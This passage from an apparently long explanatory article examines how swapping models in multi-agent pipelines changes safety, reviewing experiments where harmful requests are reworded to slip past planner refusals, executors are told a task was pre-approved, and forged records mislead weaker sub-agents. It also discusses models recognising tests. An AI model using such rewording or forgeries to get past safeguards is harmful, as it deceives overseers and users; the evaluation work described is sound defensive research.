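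Varying how strongly the executors suspect a test is more informative. The tester runs both executors on the same tickets, with and without a line stating that the ticket is part of a safety test. If the new executor is five points worse either way, suspicion probably doesn't explain the result. If the gap changes a lot, the tester shouldn't trust either figure as a forecast for real tickets. This takes four sets of runs instead of two, and measuring the change in the gap as precisely as the gap itself takes about twice as many tickets, so the total number of runs roughly quadruples. It also can't show how the executors behave with no suspicion at all, because they may suspect a test even without the line. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview has a section on a more direct approach, inhibiting the model's internal representations of test awareness. This requires access to the model's internals,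 which the company would have only with an open-weight model.

More realistic tasks also help. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku was also the safest executor in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used invented scenarios too, so some of its lead might come from suspecting that it was being tested. Last month's real tickets should look less like tests than invented ones, but the company would have to remove personal details and rebuild the files and accounts as they were at the time.

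The most realistic evidence comes from actual use, which is why OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring after deployment. But if the ticket company monitors the new executor in use, the failures it counts may harm real people. It can limit the harm by first giving the executor only tickets whose effects are easy to reverse, although the unsafe rate on those tickets may not predict how the executor will handle payroll files.

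## What happened when planners and executors were exchanged?

The four executors that looked more or less safe depending on the grader come from an experiment on why a pipeline can behave differently from the models inside it. Putting a model into a pipeline changes several things at once. A planner may refuse the task. The executor reads a list of steps instead of the original request, and may be told in its prompt that someone has already approved the work. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these changes. They also ran every executor with two different planners, so their experiment includes several component swaps.

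### Five routes to the executor

The executors were GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. In the main experiment, Claude planned for the other three, and GPT planned for Claude. The researchers wrote 30 harmful scenarios of six kinds, including data theft, fraud and sabotage. Each request had an explicit version that states the harmful aim and a reworded version that presents the action as routine work, as an attacker might.

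Each scenario ran three times in each of five conditions, which gave 90 runs per executor and condition.

| Condition | Request | What the executor reads | Does its prompt say the planner approved the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Explicit | The request | No |
| $C_2$ | Reworded | The request | No |
| $C_3$ | Reworded | The planner's output | No |
| $C_4$ | Explicit | The planner's output | Yes |
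| $C_5$ | Reworded | The planner's output | Yes |

The executors had no real tools, so the experiment measured their willingness to comply rather than actual damage. A run counted as compliance if the executor's reply went along with the harmful action or gave detailed instructions for it. Ambiguous replies counted as safe.

If each $C$ stands for the compliance rate in that condition, three contrasts separate the changes:

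$$F_1 = C_2 - C_1, \qquad F_2 = C_3 - C_2, \qquad F_3 = C_5 - C_3.$$

$F_1$ is the effect of rewording the request, $F_2$ the effect of sending it through a planner, and $F_3$ the effect of telling the executor that the planner approved it. They add up to $C_5 - C_1$, the total change from an explicit direct request to a reworded one in the full pipeline. $F_2$ compares having a planner with having none, so it is not the effect of swapping a component.

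| | GPT | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$: explicit, direct | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| $C_2$: reworded, direct | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| $C_3$: reworded, planner, no approval | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| $C_4$: explicit, full pipeline | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| $C_5$: reworded, full pipeline | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |
| $F_1$: rewording | +21 | +8 | +14 | +14 |
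| $F_2$: planner | −23 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| $F_3$: approval | +2 | −17 | +11 | +16 |
| Total | 0 | −9 | +30 | +21 |

### The safest model when asked directly

When given the explicit requests directly, Gemini complied with 8.9% and GPT with 43.3%. When the same requests went through the Claude planner, Gemini complied with 37.8% and GPT with 31.1%. That seven-point gap over 30 scenarios could easily be chance, but Gemini's 34-point advantage disappeared. A company choosing between the two as executors would miss this change if it tested them only on the explicit requests.

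Claude had the lowest compliance in the full pipeline, but it was paired with a GPT planner, so its column differs from the others by two models.

Gemini's compliance rose from 8.9% to 37.8% even when the requests were explicit, and rewording them added only one more percentage point in the full pipeline. A planner may already make a request look routine by turning it into steps, although Liu and colleagues did not compare the plans with their own rewordings.

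The plan, the approval message or both must have made Gemini more willing to comply with explicit requests. The planner refused 46.7% of these requests, but this filtering cannot be the main reason Gemini complied with so many of the rest. Gemini complied with 8.9% of the explicit requests when it received them directly. Even if the planner passed on all of those, they would make up only 17% ($8.9/53.3$) of the requests it passed on. In the pipeline, Gemini complied with roughly 65% to 71% of the requests passed on, assuming that it seldom did anything harmful after the planner refused.

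### How two effects cancelled for GPT

GPT's compliance was 43.3% in both the first condition and the full pipeline, so a tester who compared only those two would conclude that the pipeline made no difference. In between, rewording raised compliance by 21 points to 64.4%, the Claude planner lowered it by 23 points to 41.1%, and the approval message raised it by two points. The larger GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, with compliance rising from 33.3% to 61.1% after rewording and falling back to 38.9% in the full pipeline.

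To explain the fall, Liu and colleagues sorted a set of GPT's runs by what the Claude planner had done. GPT complied in 6.3% of runs when the planner refused and in 78.6% when it produced steps. They conclude that the planner protects by refusing, and that its steps can make the executor more compliant than a direct request would.

A refusal clearly protects, but the rest of the explanation is weaker. The percentages match 1 run out of 16 and 11 out of 14, and the true rate behind 11 out of 14 could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 95%. These runs also used explicit requests, so the right comparison is GPT's 43.3% on explicit direct requests, not the 64.4% on reworded ones that Liu and colleagues use. The filtering objection also holds for GPT, though not for Gemini. If the planner would have passed on every request that GPT complied with directly, GPT would have complied with 81% of the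 passed-on requests without any planner.

Refusals can't explain most of the cancellation either. $F_2$ uses reworded requests, and the Claude planner refused 8.9% of those. Even if GPT would have complied with all the refused requests, refusals would account for at most nine of the 23 points. When GPT-4o mini was both planner and executor, it refused 1.1% of reworded requests, yet $F_2$ was −24 points.

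Most of the fall must therefore have happened when the planner did produce steps. GPT complied with at most 45% of those requests, compared with 64% of all reworded requests when it received them directly. The planner may have added checks or warnings. GPT may also have answered a list of steps in a way the grader found ambiguous, which would have counted as safe. The published rates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

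### Why the average effect of a planner swap can mislead

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the planner refuses, $c_R$ the executor's compliance after a refusal and $c_S$ its compliance after the planner produces steps. The overall rate is

$$u = \rho\, c_R + (1 - \rho)\, c_S.$$

In the sorted runs, the average harm rate is $0.533 \times 6.3\% + 0.467 \times 78.6\% \approx 40\%$. Hardly any run had a 40% chance of harm, because the average combines a group in which harm was rare with one in which it was common.

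A different planner might never refuse but write such careful plans that the executor complies with only 40% of them. A test that replaced the first planner with this one would find no effect, even though the two pipelines fail in different ways. An attacker facing the first planner mainly has to avoid a refusal, and rewording makes that much easier, having cut the Claude planner's refusals from 46.7% to 8.9%. Avoiding refusals would not help an attacker against the second planner, since it never refuses.

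The tester should therefore report how often each planner refuses and, when the planner doesn't refuse, how often the executor does harm. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals by planners and executors separately, in pipelines with working tools. GPT-4o working alone refused 84.4% of harmful programming tasks at the planning stage. In a pipeline with a planner and two specialised executors, all GPT-4o, planning refusals fell to 14.4%, while refusals during execution rose from 2.5% to 35.6%. The share of harmful tasks completed rose from 9.4% to 25.6%. The executors refused some of the tasks that the planner no longer refused, and a single unsafe rate would not have shown this.

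Comparing $c_S$ between two planners can also be misleading. A planner that refuses less passes more blatant requests to the executor, which may refuse them, so $c_S$ could fall even though the plans are no safer. The tester can compare the plans more fairly by using only the tickets that both planners passed to the executor.

### The same executor with another planner

Liu and colleagues also ran each model as both planner and executor. Comparing these results with those of the main experiment shows the effect of replacing the planner while keeping the executor the same.

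| Executor | Planner in the main experiment | Total change with that planner | Total change with the executor's own model as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Claude | 0 | +17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT | −9 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude | +30 | +66 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Claude | +21 | +41 |

In the full pipeline, Gemini complied with reworded requests 38.9% of the time with the Claude planner and 75.6% of the time with a Gemini planner. Even if the three runs of each scenario count as one, the 95% interval for this 37-point difference is about 13 to 60 points. By the same cautious calculation, the 17-point difference for GPT and the 20-point difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance.

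All four executors did better with Claude as planner, but the experiment covers only eight of the 16 possible pairs. The Gemini planner was tested only with the Gemini executor, so its plans might be dangerous with any executor, or the Gemini executor might be unusually likely to follow them. Pairing the Gemini planner with the GPT executor would be a good next test.

Replacing the planner has made less difference in pipelines with working tools. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave agents on a simulated desktop computer 300 tasks with harmless instructions that could cause harm when carried out, for instance because a link led to a phishing page. Replacing a GPT-5 planner with Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered the share of unsafe tasks from about 92% to 83% when the executor was a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but only from 93% to 91% when the executor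 was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A task counted as unsafe if any of three runs caused harm, which pushed all these figures close to 100% and left little room for a difference.

Ding and colleagues provide better evidence than the sorted GPT runs do that a planner's steps can weaken an executor's caution. They gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet 43 tasks, either as the original instruction or as the full list of steps a planner had written. The unsafe rate was 27.9% with the instruction and 79.1% with the steps. Since the model and tasks were the same, filtering by the planner can't explain the gap. But the size of the gap is not typical, because the researchers had chosen tasks that Claude refused when working alone and that the pipeline never refused.

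The scaffold also affected how often the planner refused. In another test by Ding and colleagues, the planner blocked five of 80 tasks when it could hand over at most two actions at a time, and 15 when it had to hand over each task whole. Writing out the whole task may have made the danger easier to see. So two planners that look equally safe in one scaffold might differ in another.

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each planner with another model from the same developer and ran 40 harmful tasks five times each. With GPT-5-nano as executor, changing the planner from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini raised the success rate of harmful tasks from 82.5% to 85.0%, well within the noise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, changing the planner from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash lowered it from 93.0% to 83.5%, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors. With success rates this high, none of the planners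 can have refused much, so these swaps could not produce the large change that comes from replacing a planner that often refuses.

### One sentence in the executor's prompt

The approval effect, $F_3$, depends heavily on wording. Liu and colleagues reran the reworded requests through the pipeline with GPT and DeepSeek as executors, using three versions of the executor's prompt.

| What the prompt says | GPT | DeepSeek |
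|---|---|---|
| The planner has validated the task | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Process the instructions | 70.0% | 46.7% |
| Evaluate the task independently | 13.3% | 23.3% |

Changing one sentence lowered GPT's compliance by 47 points, more than changing the planner lowered Gemini's. The figures are consistent with a single run of each scenario, and GPT's compliance under the approval prompt was only 43.3% in the main experiment. But a 47-point gap is too large to be explained by that kind of variation between runs.

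The experiment is less informative about the effect of claiming approval. The neutral prompt removed that claim without adding anything, and with it GPT complied slightly more and DeepSeek slightly less, a change of three or four scenarios each. The large fall in compliance came from telling the executor to judge for itself. Adding that instruction looks like an easy precaution for the ticket company, although it would have to check that a more sceptical executor still completes ordinary tickets.

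A similar precaution did much less in *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used newer and larger models. With a safety prompt for the executor, the share of harmful tasks carried out in full fell from 77.6% to 67.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 but rose from 36.7% to 38.8% for GPT-5. The prompt told the executor to decline clearly harmful requests but let it proceed with security testing and partly comply in ambiguous cases. The difference between the two studies' results could come from the prompt's wording or from the models, so the 47-point effect is not a reliable prediction for another pipeline.

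### Which conclusions survive?

None of the 12 contrasts in the main experiment remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. With 12 tests, it compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/12$. The smallest p-value was 0.011, against a threshold of about 0.004, and none of the others met its threshold. Of the four total effects, only Gemini's 30-point rise remains significant after correction.

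A larger analysis provides much stronger evidence for the effect of rewording. Liu and colleagues adapted 84 more attack scenarios from four existing benchmarks and pooled them with a new run of the original 30. Rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and all three results remain significant after correction. For Claude, the effect was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 5.6.

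Part of this rise may be because some requests no longer sounded harmful or no longer had a harmful aim. A language model judged 74 of the 84 new pairs equivalent before the researchers revised them, but no independent person checked whether the two versions of each request had the same harmful aim. The size of the effect for GPT also depends on the grader. This result concerns how executors respond to requests and doesn't show what happens when someone replaces a planner.

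The total effects were much less stable. On the 84 new scenarios, DeepSeek's total went from +21 points to −6, GPT's stayed near zero at +2, and Gemini's fell from +30 to +10. Gemini still became less safe in the pipeline, but a company could not have predicted the +10 from the +30.

The DeepSeek results are also impossible to repeat exactly, because Liu and colleagues give only the name `deepseek-chat`, which does not refer to a fixed model version. According to DeepSeek (2026), the name pointed to its V4-Flash model from 24 April 2026 and was due to stop working three months later.

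All the models in the main experiment were small and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, but the warning about ranking models by their direct answers still holds for some newer models. Ying and colleagues tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks, first with each model alone and then with the same model as both planner and executor. Qwen3-Max was the safest alone, fully complying with 14.3% of the tasks, but the Qwen pair carried out 63.3%, the second-highest rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1% because its planner refused most tasks. Unlike the single models, the planners were also under pressure from their prompts to finish. Removing that pressure lowered the DeepSeek-V3.2 pair's rate from 77.6% to 46.9%, still above the model's 30.6% alone, so pressure explains only part of the rise for that model. Ying and colleagues did not repeat this check with Qwen.

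When the executor had simulated tools, Claude's planner refused 32.7% of tasks outright, compared with 71.4% without them. The Claude executor then refused 65.3% and made no malicious tool calls. A different executor behind the same planner might have been less cautious, so the company can't assume that a planner that made one pair safe will make another pair safe.

Some newer models resist harmful requests in almost any arrangement. In browser tasks with working tools, Hagag and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful tasks in every pipeline they tried. Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with a planner and two specialised executors. If every role used a model as resistant as GPT-5.4, a swap could hardly reduce harm on these tasks, and the tester would need stronger attacks to find out whether the choice of planner still matters.

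## What happened when a sub-agent was replaced by a weaker model?

In most of those experiments the user's request was harmful, so a cautious planner could prevent the harm by refusing. A pipeline can also do harm when the request is innocent but a document it reads is false. In the ticket pipeline, an employee might ask who approved a change to the payroll folder after someone has planted a forged approval among the real ones. Whether the answer is correct then depends on how carefully a model reads the records.

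Wang and Mannby tested this in pipelines where an orchestrator, a model with much the same job as the planner, hands a search to a sub-agent. The sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a report. The forgery succeeded in at most about 2% of runs when the sub-agent was as capable as the orchestrator, and in 11% to 61% of runs, depending on the pipeline and the forgery, when the sub-agent was a cheaper model.

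### The forged record

The test uses 180 invented facts, such as who designed a certain object, and asks a question with two possible answers about each. The models can't answer from memory because the people and objects don't exist. The genuine record stays in the file store alongside the forged one, so a careful reader can still find the right answer.

A forgery can be a fake amendment to the genuine record, an annotation by a supposed expert, or the false version repeated in several files, and a combined attack uses all three. Every forgery contains the same two clues: its date is earlier than that of the record it supposedly corrects, and it lacks a registration line that every genuine record has.

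A run counts as harmful if the pipeline answers correctly with a clean store but gives the forged answer after a forgery is added. This criterion tests a metamorphic relation, namely that adding a detectable forgery should not change the answer.

The researchers used three pipelines. Two were coding products, whose code they did not change. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the orchestrator was Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, respectively. The third pipeline was a reference scaffold of about 200 lines, which the researchers wrote and ran with several pairs of models.

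### The swap and its effect

The table gives the number of harmful runs for the four combinations of pipeline and forgery that include an equally capable sub-agent.

| Pipeline and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, annotation | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
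| Codex, annotation | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Reference, repetition | 0/540 | not run | 553/900 | 11/540 |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of replacing the sub-agent with a weaker model. For the combined forgery in Claude Code, the replacement raised the harmful rate by 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 34 to 49.

For individual model pairs in the reference scaffold, the number of harmful runs depended much more on the sub-agent than on the orchestrator. With Opus 4.6 as orchestrator, 4 of 180 runs were harmful when the sub-agent was also Opus 4.6, 98 when it was GPT-4o mini, 118 when it was GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 when it was gpt-oss-20b. With GPT-4o mini kept as sub-agent, replacing Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as orchestrator changed the count from 98 to 97.

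The other seven combinations have no equal sub-agent, so they compare only the orchestrator alone with the orchestrator and a weaker sub-agent.

| Pipeline and forgery | Orchestrator alone | With weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, amendment | 31/180 | 128/180 |
| Claude Code, amendment without the clues | 175/180 | 173/180 |
| Codex, amendment | 172/180 | 180/180 |
| Codex, amendment without the clues | 180/180 | 180/180 |
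| Codex, combined | 99/180 | 122/180 |
| Codex, repetition | 0/180 | 0/180 |
| Reference, combined | 27/180 | 149/180 |

Delegation made little difference to three of the amendment results because the orchestrator already accepted the forgery nearly every time. In Codex, the pipeline never failed under the repetition attack, with or without delegation. A weaker sub-agent does the most damage when it often misses forgeries that the orchestrator would have caught.

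Wang and Mannby report that strong orchestrators reading the store themselves made only two errors in 1,080 runs. That figure covers only the four combinations in the first table. Across all 11 combinations, the orchestrators failed in 686 of 2,340 runs, or 29%. Excluding the two forgeries without clues, they failed in 17%. A company that read only the headline figure would probably trust a strong model to handle a forged record more than it should.

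### What the controls rule out

Delegating a search might introduce errors even without an attacker. To check this, the researchers repeated the delegation with a clean store, and neither product made an error on any of the 180 facts. This rules out delegation alone as the cause, at least for simple questions with two possible answers.

Handoffs can reduce accuracy in other kinds of search too. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on looking up facts on the web, with the same model serving as orchestrator and sub-agent. Forced delegation was less accurate than a single agent in 21 of 32 comparisons. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, average accuracy was 0.75 for single agents and 0.66 with forced delegation. In one case, the user wanted the release year of a new novel, but the orchestrator asked the sub-agent for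 the release year of a song with the same title, and the sub-agent correctly gave the song's year.

With the equal sub-agent, the orchestrator still depended on a report, but one from a careful reader, and almost no harm followed. This rules out another explanation, that the harm came from the orchestrator believing any report, however well the sub-agent had read the store. The seven combinations in the second table lack this control, so delegation itself could have contributed when the amendment forgery in Claude Code went from 31 harmful runs to 128.

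The sub-agent also received different instructions from a model working alone. The orchestrator wrote a brief telling it to summarise the store's contents, whereas the model working alone had to choose between two named answers. A matched-brief control, which gives the sub-agent the same prompt as the model working alone, would show how much of the harm comes from the brief. The researchers could run this control only in their reference scaffold, and the paper gives no result. The missing result weakens the comparison between delegating and working alone, but it matters less for the swap, because the orchestrator wrote the brief for both the equal and the weaker sub-agent.

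The last control keeps the text of a false report the same but changes how it reaches the model. Models adopted the false claim in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from another agent. The 39-point difference has a 95% interval of about 22 to 56 points, so the delivery route has an effect of its own. A tester who swaps a sub-agent should make sure that the new one's report reaches the orchestrator in the same way as the old one's did.

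A label alone may not have this effect. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented another model's message as a teammate's work, as unverified tool output, or with no source. The label made no detectable difference to how often models gave up a correct answer. The two studies may disagree because this one changed only the label, while the other moved text from a message into a tool result, and because the models here also had evidence of their own.

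### A role whose model makes no difference

Another experiment used a chain of three agents. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, and the worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which gave the final answer. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. Wang and Mannby ran the chain with five aggregators: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

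The attacker misled the worker in 757 of 780 runs, and the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of those. The aggregators' error rates varied little, from 94.7% for GPT-5.6-sol to 98.0% for Sonnet 5. With an honest worker, no aggregator made an error.

Replacing only the aggregator's model had an effect of about three points at most, because no model can check a report against a record it doesn't have. When the researchers also gave the aggregators the source, none of them made an error in 780 runs, although the workers were still misled as often as before. The aggregator could therefore prevent nearly all the harm, but a tester who only swapped its model could easily conclude that this role has little to do with safety.

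In the ticket pipeline, a reviewer that sees only the executor's summary of its own work is in the same position. If four different reviewers all approve the same false summaries, the company should try giving the reviewer the ticket and the full log before concluding that reviewers are useless.

The choice of model may begin to matter once the aggregator has the source. In a related test with the source visible, 12 of 13 models never switched to the wrong answer when given the strongest argument the researchers tried, but the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo, switched for 90 of 180 facts.

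Having the evidence also protects models less on harder tasks. Gong and colleagues gave five models enough evidence to answer questions or write database queries, and selected the 2,667 cases that a model usually got right on its own. After seeing another model's message, the models got 297 of these (11%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In a check of 82 such errors, 77 matched the wrong answer in the message. Telling the models to prioritize the evidence did not help. Showing the reviewer the full log is still a good idea, but the company should test how much it helps.

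### Is a pipeline only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a pipeline's safety depends on its weakest agent. The annotation forgery results support this, since the pipeline's failure rate was closer to the weaker model's than to the orchestrator's. The pipeline failed 20 times and the weaker model 22 times in Claude Code, and 44 and 58 times in Codex. But for the combined forgery in Claude Code, the weaker model failed on 136 facts when run alone, while the pipeline failed on 75. That is roughly halfway between the two models, so the orchestrator must have made a considerable difference.

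The pipeline also often failed on facts that the weaker model handled correctly alone. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the expected number of facts in both would be

$$\frac{n_{\text{weak}} \times n_{\text{pipeline}}}{180},$$

where $n_{\text{weak}}$ and $n_{\text{pipeline}}$ are the numbers of facts on which each fails. For the annotation forgery in Claude Code, this is $22 \times 20 / 180 \approx 2.4$.

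| | Both fail, observed | Both fail, expected if unrelated | Only the pipeline fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 5 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Codex, annotation | 20 | 14.2 | 24 |
| Claude Code, combined | 57 | 56.7 | 18 |

The p-values are 0.08, 0.04 and 1.00, so only the Codex overlap is larger than chance would easily explain, and even that would not be significant after correcting for three tests. In Claude Code with the annotation forgery, 15 of the pipeline's 20 failures were on facts that Haiku had answered correctly on its own.

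The weaker sub-agent could still be causing the failures, because harm nearly disappears when a stronger model replaces it. The 180 facts are very similar, so chance may largely decide which ones a weak reader gets wrong in any one run, which would fit the 13.0% disagreement between repeated measurements. In that case the overlap would be close to the expected number even if the sub-agent caused every failure. Running the weaker model alone twice and counting the facts it fails both times would test this. If that overlap were also no larger than expected, the table would be weak evidence about the cause.

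Testing the weaker model alone gives someone choosing a sub-agent a rough warning about the pipeline. It doesn't show which tasks will fail, and the failure rate it measures may be far from the pipeline's.

It is also hard to predict which agent is the weakest. In a simulated version of the test, where the models received documents in a prompt instead of searching a store, forged documents misled Opus 5 in 91% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 100%, but Haiku 4.5 in only 26%. In the Claude Code file store, however, Haiku was far easier to mislead than Opus. Across 18 models in simulation, the models most often misled by forged documents tended to be the best at resisting another agent's unsupported claims. Testers can therefore identify the weakest agent only by measuring how each model does at the specific job and against the specific attack.

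Harm also does not always increase as the sub-agent gets less capable. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave sub-agents of four sizes adding and counting tasks, along with notes from the parent agent. The notes included one useful conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. With all 32 copies, the model with 1.7 billion parameters was 19 points less accurate than it was without notes, while the accuracy of the one with 0.6 billion hardly changed. The two larger models improved by 13 to 15 points. The smallest model also followed the outdated notes, but the useful note helped it about as much as the outdated ones hurt it. These were small models making mistakes in arithmetic, so the pattern may not apply to forged records.

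Ying and colleagues found with their DeepSeek pair that a pipeline can be less safe on harmful requests than any of its models alone. GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5% of the tasks when asked directly, but carried out 61.2% as the sub-agent of a more permissive model.

### Why the weaker sub-agent did damage

Claude Code records the sub-agent's report, so the researchers could see what reached the orchestrator. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it pointed out the missing registration details in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim once. Haiku's reports mentioned the missing details in only 96 of 180 runs.

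Harm followed 54 of the 84 reports that left out the warning (64%) and 21 of the 96 that included it (22%). The missing warning may explain part of the damage. But even with the warning, the orchestrator accepted the false claim about a fifth of the time, so the sub-agent was not the only weak point.

The annotation forgery doesn't fit this explanation as well. Haiku's reports left out the warning more often, in 125 of 180 runs, but harm followed only 16 of those reports (13%). It followed 4 of the 55 reports that included the warning (7%), and chance could easily explain the difference.

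Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check the original record. For the combined forgery, Opus 5 used tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They call this explanation a hypothesis, because delegation also changes the text that the orchestrator sees. A further problem is that in Claude Code, the researchers forced delegation by removing the orchestrator's file tools, so it couldn't have opened the record.

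A better test, which the researchers have not run, would keep the delegation and either require or forbid one look at the original record. Their explanation does have some support, because the attack did not transfer to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

### How closely the test resembles ordinary use

Forced delegation measures the harmful rate when the orchestrator delegates, not the overall rate a user would experience. If an orchestrator free to choose delegated 20% of its searches, and the rates for the combined forgery in Claude Code stayed the same, the overall harmful rate would be $0.2 \times 41.7\% + 0.8 \times 0.6\%$, or about 9%. It could be higher if the orchestrator mostly delegated large searches, where forgeries are hard to spot.

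Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper models as the sub-agents that the products start by default, but the developers' documentation doesn't support this for current versions. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the built-in search agent in Claude Code always ran on Haiku before version 2.1.198, and now uses the main conversation's model, with Opus as the upper limit. Users can still choose a cheaper sub-agent to save money. For many users, the default models still differ when the main conversation runs on Fable, a more expensive model than Opus, because the search agent then runs on Opus. The researchers did not test that pairing.

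Codex sub-agents also use the parent's model unless the user chooses another. OpenAI's *Subagents* states that Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. In newer documentation, OpenAI says project instructions can also trigger delegation, and recommends GPT-5.6-terra for quick searches that mostly involve reading. OpenAI therefore recommends the tested Codex pairing, but it is not the default. With default settings, both products' sub-agents would usually be closer to the equal sub-agent in the first table, which made one error in 540 runs.

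Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks in which a model picks between two answers. The researchers repeated the combined attack in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. The orchestrator working on its own never failed in 59 runs, but with a weaker sub-agent it failed in 8, 10 and 14 of 20 runs in the three settings. The effect isn't confined to one style of document, but these tests also required a choice between two answers. A wrong answer about who approved a folder change becomes harmful only when another agent acts on it, and the study did not measure how often that would happen.

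A company that wants to keep a cheaper sub-agent may be able to avoid much of the damage by adding a defence. In a test with 40 runs per arrangement, the forgery succeeded 15 times without a defence, three times when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, and once with a simple warning that the store might be unreliable. The difference between three and one could easily be chance, so the company could start with the warning, which is easier to add, and then run the swap again.

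## Can replacing one model at a time reveal interactions?

The harm done by a weaker sub-agent depended partly on how the orchestrator treated its report. In general, the effect of replacing one model can depend on which models fill the other roles, and a tester who replaces only one model at a time may miss this.

Suppose the ticket company wants to replace both its planner and its executor, and the true unsafe rates on its adversarial tickets are:

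| | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Old planner** | 10% | 12% |
| **New planner** | 12% | 50% |

Replacing either model alone adds two percentage points. If the two effects simply added up, replacing both would give 14%. The true rate is 50%, so the single swaps miss 36 points. This is the interaction:

$$I = u_{11} - u_{10} - u_{01} + u_{00} = 50 - 12 - 12 + 10 = 36.$$

The first subscript is 1 if the planner is new, and the second is 1 if the executor is new. The new planner adds 2 points with the old executor and 38 with the new one, and the interaction is the difference between those effects. Single swaps never measure $u_{11}$, so repeating them can't reveal the interaction.

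*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar quantity for agents trained by trial and error. It is the amount by which the safety effect of changing several agents at once exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The paper also shows that unchanged agents can sometimes offset the harm that changed ones would do. Replacing only one model leaves all the others in place, so they may offset the harm it would do.

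### Points or odds?

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Many statistical models add effects on the log-odds scale, where a rate $u$ becomes $\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$, because the resulting rates always stay between 0% and 100%. The table compares the two scales for three sets of unsafe rates.

| Both old | New planner only | New executor only | Both new | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
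|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 12% | 50% | +36 | +1.8 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 36% | +6 | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, each new model multiplies the odds of harm by 2.25 whichever model it works with, so there is no interaction in log-odds. But when the company installs both, the harm rate is still six points higher than adding the effects of the single swaps would give. Points are the better scale for deciding whether to install the models because they translate directly into numbers of harmful runs. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

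The choice of scale matters less when an effect changes direction. If the new planner raises the unsafe rate with one executor and lowers it with another, there is an interaction on both of these scales, and on any other scale that keeps the rates in the same order.

### What an interaction costs to measure

An interaction combines four measured rates, while a simple difference combines two. If each run has variance $\sigma^2$ and each configuration gets $n$ independent runs, then

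$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{interaction}) = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference therefore takes twice as many runs per configuration. If the interaction is half as large as the difference, it takes eight times as many, because halving an effect quadruples the runs needed. For example, with unsafe rates between 10% and 15%, one run per ticket and 80% power:

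| Effect to detect | Runs per configuration | Configurations | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 5 points | 690 | 2 | 1,380 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 1,380 | 4 | 5,530 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 5,530 | 4 | 22,100 |

Running the same tickets in every configuration would probably reduce all these numbers. Very large interactions take few runs to find. About 34 runs per configuration would be enough for the 36-point interaction, provided that the tester runs the combination.

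A factorial design needs more configurations, but it partly makes up for this by using every run in each role's comparison. With two models for each of three roles and 4,000 runs in total, a one-at-a-time design has four configurations of 1,000 runs, so each comparison uses 1,000 runs with the old model and 1,000 with the new one. The full factorial has eight configurations of 500 runs, and each role's comparison uses 2,000 runs with each model. However, the result is an average over the models in the other roles, so it may differ from the effect the company would get.

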